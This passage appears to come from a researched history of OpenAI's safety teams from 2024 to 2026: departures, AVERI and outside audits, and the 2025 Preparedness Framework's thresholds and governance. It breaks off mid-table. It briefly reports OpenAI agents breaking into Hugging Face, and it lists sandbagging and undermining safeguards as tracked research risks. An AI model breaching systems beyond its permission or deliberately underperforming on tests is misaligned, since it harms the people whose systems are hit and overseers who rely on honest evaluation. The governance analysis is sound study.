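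The senators are just as unlikely to have been reacting to the move. They wrote a day before it became public and mentioned neither Madry nor Preparedness. The latest press report in their footnotes is from 13 July, before OpenAI told its staff about the move.

There could still be a common cause. Two of the *Washington Post* stories that the senators cited appeared on 12 and 13 July, a few days before the staff announcement. The senators cited the earlier one when asking whether outsiders could test OpenAI's systems before release, which is close to the Preparedness team's work. Public criticism of the testing may have made OpenAI want to reorganise the people who did it. No one with knowledge of the decision has said so, though, and Altman's stated reason was to unify the safety work. Criticism of OpenAI's safety practices was so frequent that summer that almost any change to a safety team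 would have come within days of some of it.

### What Madry did next

Madry stayed at OpenAI for almost two more years, leaving in May 2026. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, later in 2024, but his share in that work is not publicly clear, and the reports of his reassignment do not link him to a particular model. According to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he wrote in a farewell post that he expected one of AI's biggest effects to be on how companies understand, decide and operate, and that he wanted to build what should come next.

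Madry returned within five months of leaving. On 19 October 2026 he posted that he had thought he was leaving OpenAI, but that his time away had become "more of a sabbatical". He added that "we've since entered a different regime of AI progress" in which safety had to become a central priority. Pachocki wrote that he had asked Madry to return and work with him on the pace of progress and what it should mean for OpenAI's strategy. Altman thanked Madry for accepting "our request to come take this on". In September, OpenAI had for the first time rated a model, Astra, at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

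Madry's return makes it less likely that he and Altman had fallen out badly in 2024, since chief executives don't usually ask back people they have fallen out with. It is weaker evidence about why he lost the Preparedness job. OpenAI could have valued him but found him inconvenient in that post, and it had two years and several safety crises in which to change its mind. Madry's own account of his priorities mildly supports OpenAI's version. He wrote that when he left in 2026, making AI more useful to people had seemed to him the most important thing, which suggests he was drawn to that work and not simply assigned to it.

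According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), neither he nor Pachocki gave a formal title for the new job.

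## Miles Brundage's exit and the end of the AGI Readiness team, October 2024

On Wednesday 23 October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI that Friday, after more than six years there. He also said that OpenAI would move the members of AGI Readiness, the team he led, to other teams. OpenAI had closed Superalignment in May and moved Madry off Preparedness in July, so much of the press covered Brundage as the next safety leader to fall out with the company. His farewell post was milder and more specific than that coverage.

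### The reasons he gave

The first reason Brundage gave for leaving was opportunity cost. He had no time for several research topics he thought important, and he believed his work on some of them would have more effect outside the industry.

Brundage counted the limits on publishing among the drawbacks of staying at OpenAI. People now examined the company's work from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He had not always agreed with OpenAI's approach to reviewing publications, but he thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's. For him, the limits had "become too much".

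Brundage also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and that the public is right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He thought policymakers needed to act faster, but that claims about the speed of AI progress "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". He accepted that he would lose access to some inside information by leaving, but thought enough was public to make the case.

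Finally, Brundage felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He had told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. The rest of his job concerned the world's readiness for AGI, including how governments should regulate OpenAI, and he expected to be more effective at that from outside. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

### What others read into the exit

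Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI had placed "increasingly restrictive limits" on what Brundage could say in published research. Obsolete's *End of an Era* took Brundage's post to mean that the company was policing his publications too harshly. Both pieces mentioned Helen Toner, the former board member whom Altman had criticised over a paper she co-wrote. Brundage himself wrote only that the limits had become too much for him, which could mean either that OpenAI had tightened them or that he wanted to write about more subjects than before. He did not name any paper that the company had blocked.

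Meyer also suggested a motive that Brundage didn't mention. Brundage's job had narrowed over the years, from methods of safety testing and current questions of AI governance to the handling of a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired senior policy people above or alongside him, including Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. In Silicon Valley this is called "getting layered". Meyer guessed that the final straw may have been losing the economics group to a new chief economist, which fits the timing, since the group had left Brundage's team shortly before he resigned. But Brundage had not responded to Meyer's questions by publication. In his post he thanked his managers for trusting him with more and more responsibility, though that might be politeness and is weak evidence either way.

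Obsolete suggested that the post was so gentle because publicly accusing a company of neglecting safety can put pressure on it but also deters safety-minded people from joining. Brundage did care who worked at OpenAI. He recommended it to most people who could get a job there, especially in safety and security, and wrote that culture mattered a lot at AI companies because regulation determined so little of what they did. He also listed Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, among those who commented on drafts. The lack of grievances in the post is therefore weak evidence that he had none, though Obsolete granted that he might simply have had few. His stated reasons for leaving are better supported, because he spent the next two years doing the independent policy work he said he was leaving to do.

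### "Not ready", and what the headlines made of it

Brundage's most widely quoted judgement was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready when it matters, and gave no verdict on the second. He wrote that it depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turn out to be, and he counted recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction. He thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

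Brundage used "ready for AGI" fairly broadly, to mean being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and for people's benefit. "Not ready" is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, because a company can be unready for future systems and still handle its current ones properly. Brundage did not claim in the post that OpenAI had released an unsafe model.

Some coverage left out parts of this. The Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI's AGI Czar Quits* (2024) reposted a story whose headline says he quit, "Saying the Company Isn't ready For What It's Building". The headline singles out OpenAI, though Brundage had included every frontier lab, and it makes the judgement sound like his reason for resigning. TweakTown was more careful and quoted his point about being on track, but it wrote that his departure had triggered the end of the team. Brundage didn't describe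 the order of events. OpenAI may have closed the team because he was leaving, or he may have left partly because the team was already losing people and work.

"Czar" also suggests more authority than Brundage had. In *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*, Rafieyan accurately described him as senior policy adviser and head of the AGI Readiness team. In October 2024 the Preparedness team under Quiñonero Candela and Weng, not Brundage, was responsible for the tests that OpenAI used in deciding whether to release a model. The confusion is understandable because his earlier teams had worked on red teaming and system cards, before OpenAI had a separate team to measure catastrophic risk.

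### What the team was working on

The team's subjects in 2024 had little in common except that few other people at the company had reason to study them.

One was computing power. A paper that Brundage co-wrote and quotes in his post argues that governments should pay particular attention to the hardware behind AI because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A government can find a large data centre, refuse to let someone buy chips, and count the chips a buyer already has. Very few companies make the hardware, so there are few places to check. Software, data and talent are much harder to control. Brundage concluded that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees what happens to advanced chips after export, needed more money and staff.

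The team was also developing a framework of capability levels for AGI. Brundage thought the term encouraged people to imagine a line that a system either has or hasn't crossed, whereas levels would let a company or government prepare for one degree of capability at a time. The work was unfinished when he left, and he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI soon.

Rosie Campbell listed her work as evaluations of dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and digital sentience, the question of whether an AI system could have experiences. Other groups at OpenAI had commercial or legal reasons to work on the first two, but no other group was an obvious place for work on digital sentience when the company began to distribute the team.

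### Where the work went

The economists had the clearest destination. Pamela Mishkin's Economic Research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The group continued its economic research under a leader with more standing in Washington than Brundage had. Chatterji had been chief economist at the US Commerce Department and an adviser in the Obama and Biden White Houses.

Some projects went to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. Brundage was working with Achiam on the transfer when he wrote his post, but did not list the projects. He wrote that the other members of AGI Readiness would join other teams, which he did not name.

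An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that "we fully support Miles' decision to pursue his policy research outside industry" (*OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*). The spokesperson expected Brundage to have a wider impact as an independent researcher and to keep raising the standard of policymaking in industry and government. In the remarks that CNBC and Meyer quoted, the company did not mention the team or explain why it was closing. CNBC attributed the news of the disbanding to Brundage.

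OpenAI also offered to support Brundage's next project with funding, free API use, and early access to new models, and assured him it would not ask to review his work before publication. He appreciated the offer but had not decided whether to accept, because doing so could compromise his independence or the perception of it.

### The departures of Campbell and Adler

Campbell left at the end of 2024. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for OpenAI's programming interface, and later moved to Policy Research, where she worked closely with Brundage. (NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* gives 2021 as the year she joined AGI Readiness, which is too early.) In a farewell message to colleagues, she wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside the company.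 She praised OpenAI for supporting what she called a neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research, but no longer saw "a place for me to continue doing this kind of work internally".

This is the most direct evidence about what happened to the part of the team that OpenAI dispersed. Someone who did the work wrote it at the time, to people who could have contradicted her. It is still one person's experience, and a colleague who studied, say, the regulation of frontier models may have found a new team easily.

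She also wrote that she had been unsettled by changes over the past year or so and by the loss of many people who had shaped the company's culture. She urged those who stayed to take seriously that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. In May 2026, Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his case against OpenAI, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). NeuronFeed quotes her testimony that "over time it became more like a product-focused organization". Her testimony for one side in a lawsuit deserves some caution, but it is consistent with what she had told colleagues eighteen months earlier, before she became a witness. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the advisory jury found for OpenAI and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

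Steven Adler's departure is weaker evidence about the team, because it is unclear whether he belonged to AGI Readiness when it closed. He left in mid-November 2024 after four years of safety work and announced it on X the following January. NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025) lists dangerous capability evaluations and the safety and control of agents among his subjects, which overlap with Campbell's. OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, drawing on his LinkedIn profile, describes him as a safety lead who ran research and programmes for product launches and speculative long-term systems. Brundage thanked Adler for comments on Brundage's own farewell post.

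His stated concern also extended beyond OpenAI. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported his view that the global race towards AGI was a "very risky gamble". He wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems working towards human goals, and that racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. He might have left even if the team had remained intact, but his exit removed someone with experience of its subjects just as other teams were supposed to take them over.

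### The short life of Mission Alignment

Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, a month before Brundage resigned. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and two senior researchers announced the same day that they were leaving. OpenAI disbanded the team about sixteen months later, in early 2026, and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported.

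The mission alignment team's name caused some confusion because it suggests alignment in the technical sense. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, described the team as formed to keep OpenAI's models safe and in line with human values. Platformer said it was meant to promote the company's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI's account was closer to Platformer's. According to The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the project was "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission" and that the work "continues throughout the organization". Panda reported that the company called the change a routine reorganisation.

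If OpenAI described the Mission Alignment team correctly, closing it in 2026 did little harm to technical safety work, because the team did not test or train models. But if the team was a support function for explaining the mission, it was a strange choice in October 2024 to take over research on how governments should handle advanced AI. Either the projects Brundage handed over were of a different kind, perhaps closer to internal culture and public communication, or the team once had a larger purpose than the one OpenAI gave when closing it. It is hard to tell which without a list of the transferred projects. In both cases, the projects had to move again less than a year and a half after the first transfer.

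Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist. He said he would study how the world will change in response to AI and AGI, working with Jason Pruet, a physicist at the company. He wanted to identify early what could go wrong and give people, scientists and policymakers the information to deal with it. With this role, OpenAI returned to work close to the half of Brundage's old job that concerned the world's readiness. Pruet was the only collaborator named, and it was unclear at the time whether Achiam would build a team. Achiam left the company later in 2026.

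### Brundage and the case for outside auditors

Brundage co-founded a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in 2025 and launched it publicly on 15 January 2026. It aims to get independent experts to audit the companies that build the most capable models. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that OpenAI and its rivals "kind of write their own rules," a blunter description of their safety practices than he had given in his farewell post.

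Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that in an audit, as AVERI uses the term, outsiders verify a company's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against a standard. Both tasks require secure access to information that the company doesn't publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Adler co-authored, sets out how this could work. It grades audits by how much confidence they could give an outsider. Level 1 involves some third-party testing with limited access, roughly what the labs already bought from outside firms in January 2026. Level 4 would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

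AVERI is a think tank that plans some pilot audits, develops tools and standards, and looks for ways to make companies want auditors, but it does not intend to become a large auditing firm. Brundage told Kahn that large customers might demand an audit before buying, that insurers might refuse to cover AI companies without one, and that investors might ask for one to avoid unknown risks. At launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. Some of the money came from current and former non-executive employees of AI companies.

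AVERI's independence from OpenAI remained in question. Brundage wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab had offered AVERI credits for using their models, and that no donor provided a majority of its funding. Credits from five rivals compromise AVERI less than credits from one would, but it still wants to set standards for companies that are offering it credits.

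In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl compares AI auditors to credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to grade packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst would not give the top grade. Scholl expects AI companies that choose their own auditors to do the same. He was criticizing a proposal from Fathom, a nonprofit that also funds AVERI, for the government to license private verifiers and let developers opt in. Brundage had already warned against auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to turn a profit. He proposed a supervisor modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, with the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Such a supervisor would make lenient audits riskier for auditors, but it would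 not stop companies from preferring the most lenient licensed firm.

By April 2026, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, were discussing the case for auditing whole organisations instead of individual models. This matters for a company like OpenAI, where a model's rating depends on who runs the tests, who reads the results and who can overrule them. An undated MATS profile, *Miles Brundage*, names him as AVERI's executive director. By September, AVERI's director of standards was Patricia Paskov, whom NPR interviewed for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Outside evaluators and AI companies told NPR that the science was far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

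That month, several AI companies including OpenAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. AVERI was not one of them, which fits its choice not to audit at scale. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four organisations' access to unreleased models, source code, training data and the engineers responsible. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

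This goes beyond the limited access of AVERI's Level 1 but is narrower than an audit of the organisation, since each assessor has a defined technical question and none is assigned to check how OpenAI makes release decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than that pledge.

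Brundage's advocacy probably wasn't the main cause of the change. He had argued for outside auditing since before he left OpenAI, but the company moved after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and political pressure had grown. By then, his work had produced detailed proposals. OpenAI now also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would place outside evaluators in the leading labs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour on their own, and asks what will happen when one of them finds a problem.

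## Preparedness without a dedicated head, 2025

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run OpenAI's Preparedness team since Madry's reassignment, announced on LinkedIn on 14 April 2025 that he had become an intern. He had joined a team working on healthcare uses of AI three weeks earlier, eleven years after he last committed code. OpenAI had not announced the change. The newsletter Obsolete first reported it on 15 April in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Around noon that day, shortly after Obsolete asked for comment, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework.

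The timing of the new framework was probably not as bad as it looks. OpenAI can't have produced it in reply to a reporter, because it is 21 pages long and a spokesperson told Obsolete that Quiñonero Candela "was really closely involved" in preparing it. At most, the reporter's question led OpenAI to publish it sooner.

### An exit in stages

Quiñonero Candela gave a fuller account that July in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a conversation on the company's forum. At the end of 2024, as he was "wrapping up my stint on preparedness", he decided to ask for what he really wanted. When Altman offered him a bigger role, he asked to be an intern. He said he had felt more and more like an imposter as a manager because he was talking in meetings about things he had not built. By July he was OpenAI's head of recruiting, speaking at an event about getting hired there, where he was unlikely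 to air a grievance. But the account agrees with his LinkedIn post, and Obsolete, which criticised the company's secrecy about the change, did not report that anyone had pushed him out.

The date he stopped being Head of Preparedness is less clear. By his own account he was winding down at the end of 2024. He started as an intern around 24 March 2025. The spokesperson said in mid-April that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for two months, or since about mid-February. Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, an online copy of his career profile, gives April as the end of the job and lists him as a former chair of the SAG. It also dates the start of the job to March 2024, but that is more likely when he joined the company, since Madry was head until July. If the profile is right, Agarwal probably took over the committee from him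 about a month before he left the team, and the public learned of both changes together.

He spent about three months on the health team, where he wrote tests of how well models answer real healthcare questions. He became head of recruiting in June, after OpenAI's chief people officer told him she needed one. According to Stackforce, he left that job in February 2026 for a hands-on technical post. The spokesperson had said in April 2025 that he would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity", but none of the later jobs in his profile includes such work.

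### Who does what to one model

The spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organisation and gathered "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", with one-year terms and rotating leadership. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, including capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including deciding which mitigations a model needed.

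The framework describes the terms slightly differently. Members of the SAG serve for one year and leadership can reappoint them, while the chair's role is "expected to rotate" on no fixed schedule. The framework does not name the members or mention a Preparedness team or a head of one. The SAG works with an unnamed "safety organization leader", most likely Johannes Heidecke, who ran Safety Systems.

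| | December 2023 framework | April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The Preparedness team | Unnamed staff, spread over several teams according to the spokesperson |
| When they measure | Before, during and after training, including at every doubling of effective computing power | Before each covered release, and during training if forecasts justify it |
| Who recommends | The SAG | The SAG |
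| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he designates | The same |
| What reaches the board | A monthly report | Whatever its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sees of the process or asks for |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board |

M, the invented model from earlier, helps students with a single biology course to plan a known pathogen. In 2025, staff first run automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests M may have reached a threshold. The staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the SAG. A trial with real students now counts as a "deep dive", which the SAG can request if it wants more evidence. If M stays below the indicative scores, the SAG may conclude that it isn't High without requesting a deep dive.

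If the SAG finds that M is High, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with M, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that it works. OpenAI might claim that M refuses dangerous requests even under attack, that monitors catch anyone who gets past the refusals, or that only trusted laboratories have access. Each claim needs its own test. To test the first, experts try to break the refusals and record how much effort it takes.

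Under the first framework, the team would have rerun the student trial on the safeguarded model and looked for a score of Medium. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed", reasonably, because a rerun would provide little information about how quickly monitors would catch a real attacker. But the SAG now has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and outsiders can't check that judgement as easily as a score.

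The SAG can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or his designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

Nobody below the board has a veto. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, or report a suspected breach of the framework. SAG members can disagree, but the chair, whom leadership appoints, makes the group's final decisions. The Head of Preparedness had been no more independent of leadership than the chair is.

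The new arrangement may be better in one respect. If Stackforce is right that Quiñonero Candela chaired the SAG, the same person for a while led the tests and chaired the committee that judged them, and the restructuring separated those jobs. But below the SAG there was no longer a known person who saw all the evidence on a model and answered for its quality. A committee can ask for another test, but only if someone notices that one is missing. This was difficult even before the change. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it. Putting governance in one place might have helped with that, at least for people inside the company.

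The first framework promised the board a monthly report. The second instead gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and the power to require reports from leadership. Directors can still get the information, but they now have to know what to ask for and request it. OpenAI's list of twelve key changes at the end of the second framework does not mention that the monthly report was dropped.

Outsiders could not enforce any of this in April 2025 because the framework was a voluntary policy. OpenAI later wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

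### What the second framework tracks

In the second framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with tools from about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualify, and the framework no longer has Low or Medium levels.

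| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds working, previously unknown exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and runs new attacks given only a goal |
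| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Automates AI research fully, for example by making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model rated High needs tighter security, and in the biological and cyber categories it also needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. In the cyber category, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully before using it widely inside the company. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done when it published the framework.

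In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber, because no other category triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI's staff underrate a model's hacking ability, they also won't check whether it might act against its operators.

The biological threshold also changed. Under the 2023 text, a model was rated High if it let an expert develop a new threat. Under the 2025 text, a model is rated High if it helps novices make known threats, and Critical if it lets an expert develop a new threat that is dangerous enough. A model that helps experts make a moderately dangerous new agent fits neither definition. Such a model would probably help novices too, so the gap may never matter in practice.

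OpenAI split the old model autonomy category into three. Self-improvement became a tracked category, while long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without direction) and autonomous replication (surviving and acquiring resources without help) became research categories. Three more research categories cover sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats, which OpenAI moved out of the tracked group partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information.

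For research categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds and does not have to measure these capabilities at each release. It does list possible responses. For instance, if a model is High in any tracked category and can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that those safeguards would still work despite that ability.

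OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no operational part in its work. That is mostly true, since neither level blocked a release. But outsiders did get a warning when a model moved from Low to Medium, and OpenAI now publishes only whether a model has reached High. OpenAI also gave its yearly safety drills lower priority, in favour of continuous attacks on its own safeguards.

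### Persuasion

Persuasion is no longer in the framework. OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria and that many of them call for solutions across society, such as laws on tracing the origin of AI-made content. The company said it would rely on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and on its investigations of misuse.

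Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over OpenAI's decision to deal with persuasion through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be gravely dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive to me". But an anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought the approach was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a chemical attack.

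The anonymous researcher makes a better case than OpenAI does. In 2023, OpenAI defined Critical persuasion as a model's ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and it is hard to see how that would not be severe. Persuasion more plausibly fails the requirement that a risk be measurable, but OpenAI does not say which of its five criteria it thinks persuasion fails. Investigators can still catch an influence campaign after a model is released, but a persuasion score can no longer stop the release.

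Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models were getting closer to them.

### If a rival releases first

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its summary of the framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, read the line as a signal that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone".

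OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release only after rigorously confirming that the release has happened. It must also judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it. Goldman and Kahn left out these conditions when they wrote that OpenAI would even consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

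The conditions impose some limits, but they are weaker than they look. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs very few to have stronger ones. The condition about overall risk should be a stricter limit, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, after the rival has increased it, when one more model may seem to add little. Every developer could reason the same way about the one before it.

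Public acknowledgement is therefore the most useful condition, but there may be a way around it. When the SAG decides whether a High model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies. A rival's careless release could lead the SAG to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, without anyone invoking the special provision. OpenAI may not intend this, but the text does not rule it out.

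### The promise to test fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, wrote on X that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, a change the company had not advertised, and that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was "overall happy" to see the update, and that it had probably taken a lot of work that was not strictly required.

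The 2023 rules called for tests on copies of a model fine-tuned for a particular misuse. In the 2025 text, OpenAI promises to test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. The text gives fine-tuning as an example of a further step to take "if the weights will be released". It also says that when OpenAI fine-tunes a model already found to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a large jump in ability.

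Adler was right that OpenAI narrowed the fine-tuning requirement "quietly". In its list of changes, OpenAI said that the new version provides "more detail" on how the company draws out a model's capabilities, but did not mention the narrower requirement.

Neither Obsolete nor Goldman and Kahn reported a reply from OpenAI to Adler's point, so the company's defence has to come from its framework. There, OpenAI argues that a test should match what an attacker could get. Someone who uses a model through OpenAI's website cannot retrain it, and if OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, that can count as a new release that needs a new assessment.

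This leaves out theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune them, and the first framework required tighter security partly for that reason. Under the second, a model gets High-level security only if the tests rate it High. If a model would rate High only after fine-tuning, its weights could have weaker protection than they need. How often this happens depends on how much fine-tuning adds to a model that already answers every request.

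OpenAI did run such tests when it released model weights later that year. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how the company had tested whether someone could maliciously fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b until it reached High in biology or cybersecurity. The review's 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. OpenAI had limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Even with these limits, the outside review went beyond what the framework required.

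### The board committee's original staff

Obsolete found that only two of the five staff members who joined the board's Safety and Security Committee in 2024 were still in the same or similar jobs in April 2025. That number had not fallen since the end of November.

The other three, Madry, Weng and Schulman, had run Preparedness, Safety Systems and alignment, so the committee had lost everyone whose main job was the safety of the models. Their departure matters less than it would have in 2024 if the staff were there only to help with the initial 90-day review. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI describes the SSC as a committee of the board and gives staff no seats on it. But the board depends on leadership for information, and it no longer has a Head of Preparedness to consult. A spokesperson declined to tell Obsolete why Altman had left the committee.

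### Whether anyone held the title

OpenAI did not publicly name a Head of Preparedness between April and December 2025. When Obsolete asked about Quiñonero Candela's exit, the spokesperson pointed to Agarwal and the SAG and did not mention a successor. OpenAI was advertising the job by 28 December, when SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that Quiñonero Candela's move had left the role "without a dedicated permanent head".

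Agarwal came closest to filling the role. She had the governance half of the old job, including judging which safeguards a model needed, but the spokesperson did not describe her as running the tests. Part of the governance work already existed under the first framework, when the SAG also advised leadership.

Someone may also have managed the testers day to day. The Information had reported in 2024 that Tejal Patwardhan would do much of that, but there is no public confirmation that she or anyone else was acting head in 2025. It is also unclear how far the team had broken up. In July, Quiñonero Candela, its former head, still described Preparedness in the present tense as "an amazing team". A January 2026 job posting, OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), placed the role in the Safety Systems department. Most likely, a group called Preparedness continued inside Safety Systems under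 a manager whom OpenAI did not name, while other teams did part of its former work.

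## The search for a new head of Preparedness, December 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI advertised for a new Head of Preparedness on 18 December 2025, eight months after the public learned that Quiñonero Candela had left the job. The date comes from an archived copy of the listing, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* (2025). Altman wrote about the vacancy on X on 27 December, and most of the press coverage followed his post. On 3 February 2026 he announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who worked at Anthropic, would take the job.

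### The job listing

OpenAI offered base pay of $555,000 a year, plus equity. Some outlets rounded this to $550,000, and Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, wrote "as much as $555,000", but the listing gave $555,000 as both the minimum and the maximum. The salary made headlines, though it was only about a tenth above the top of the range for a research job on the same team. The listing for that job, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, was online by June 2026 and offered $380,000 to $500,000. The equity may have differed by more, but OpenAI did not publish the amounts.

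The post was in Safety Systems, the department Heidecke ran. OpenAI did not say who the new head would report to, but it was most likely Heidecke. If so, one person would again be responsible for both the tests and the safeguards, as Weng had been in 2024.

OpenAI wanted a "directly responsible leader" for capability evaluations, threat models (accounts of how someone could use a model to cause severe harm) and mitigations. The new head would lead a small team and work with others across the company. The role reunited much of the work that OpenAI had spread over several teams that spring. Governance probably stayed separate, because the listing includes it among the groups the new head would work with.

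The table sets the duties in the listing against the April 2025 framework.

| | The new head's part | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
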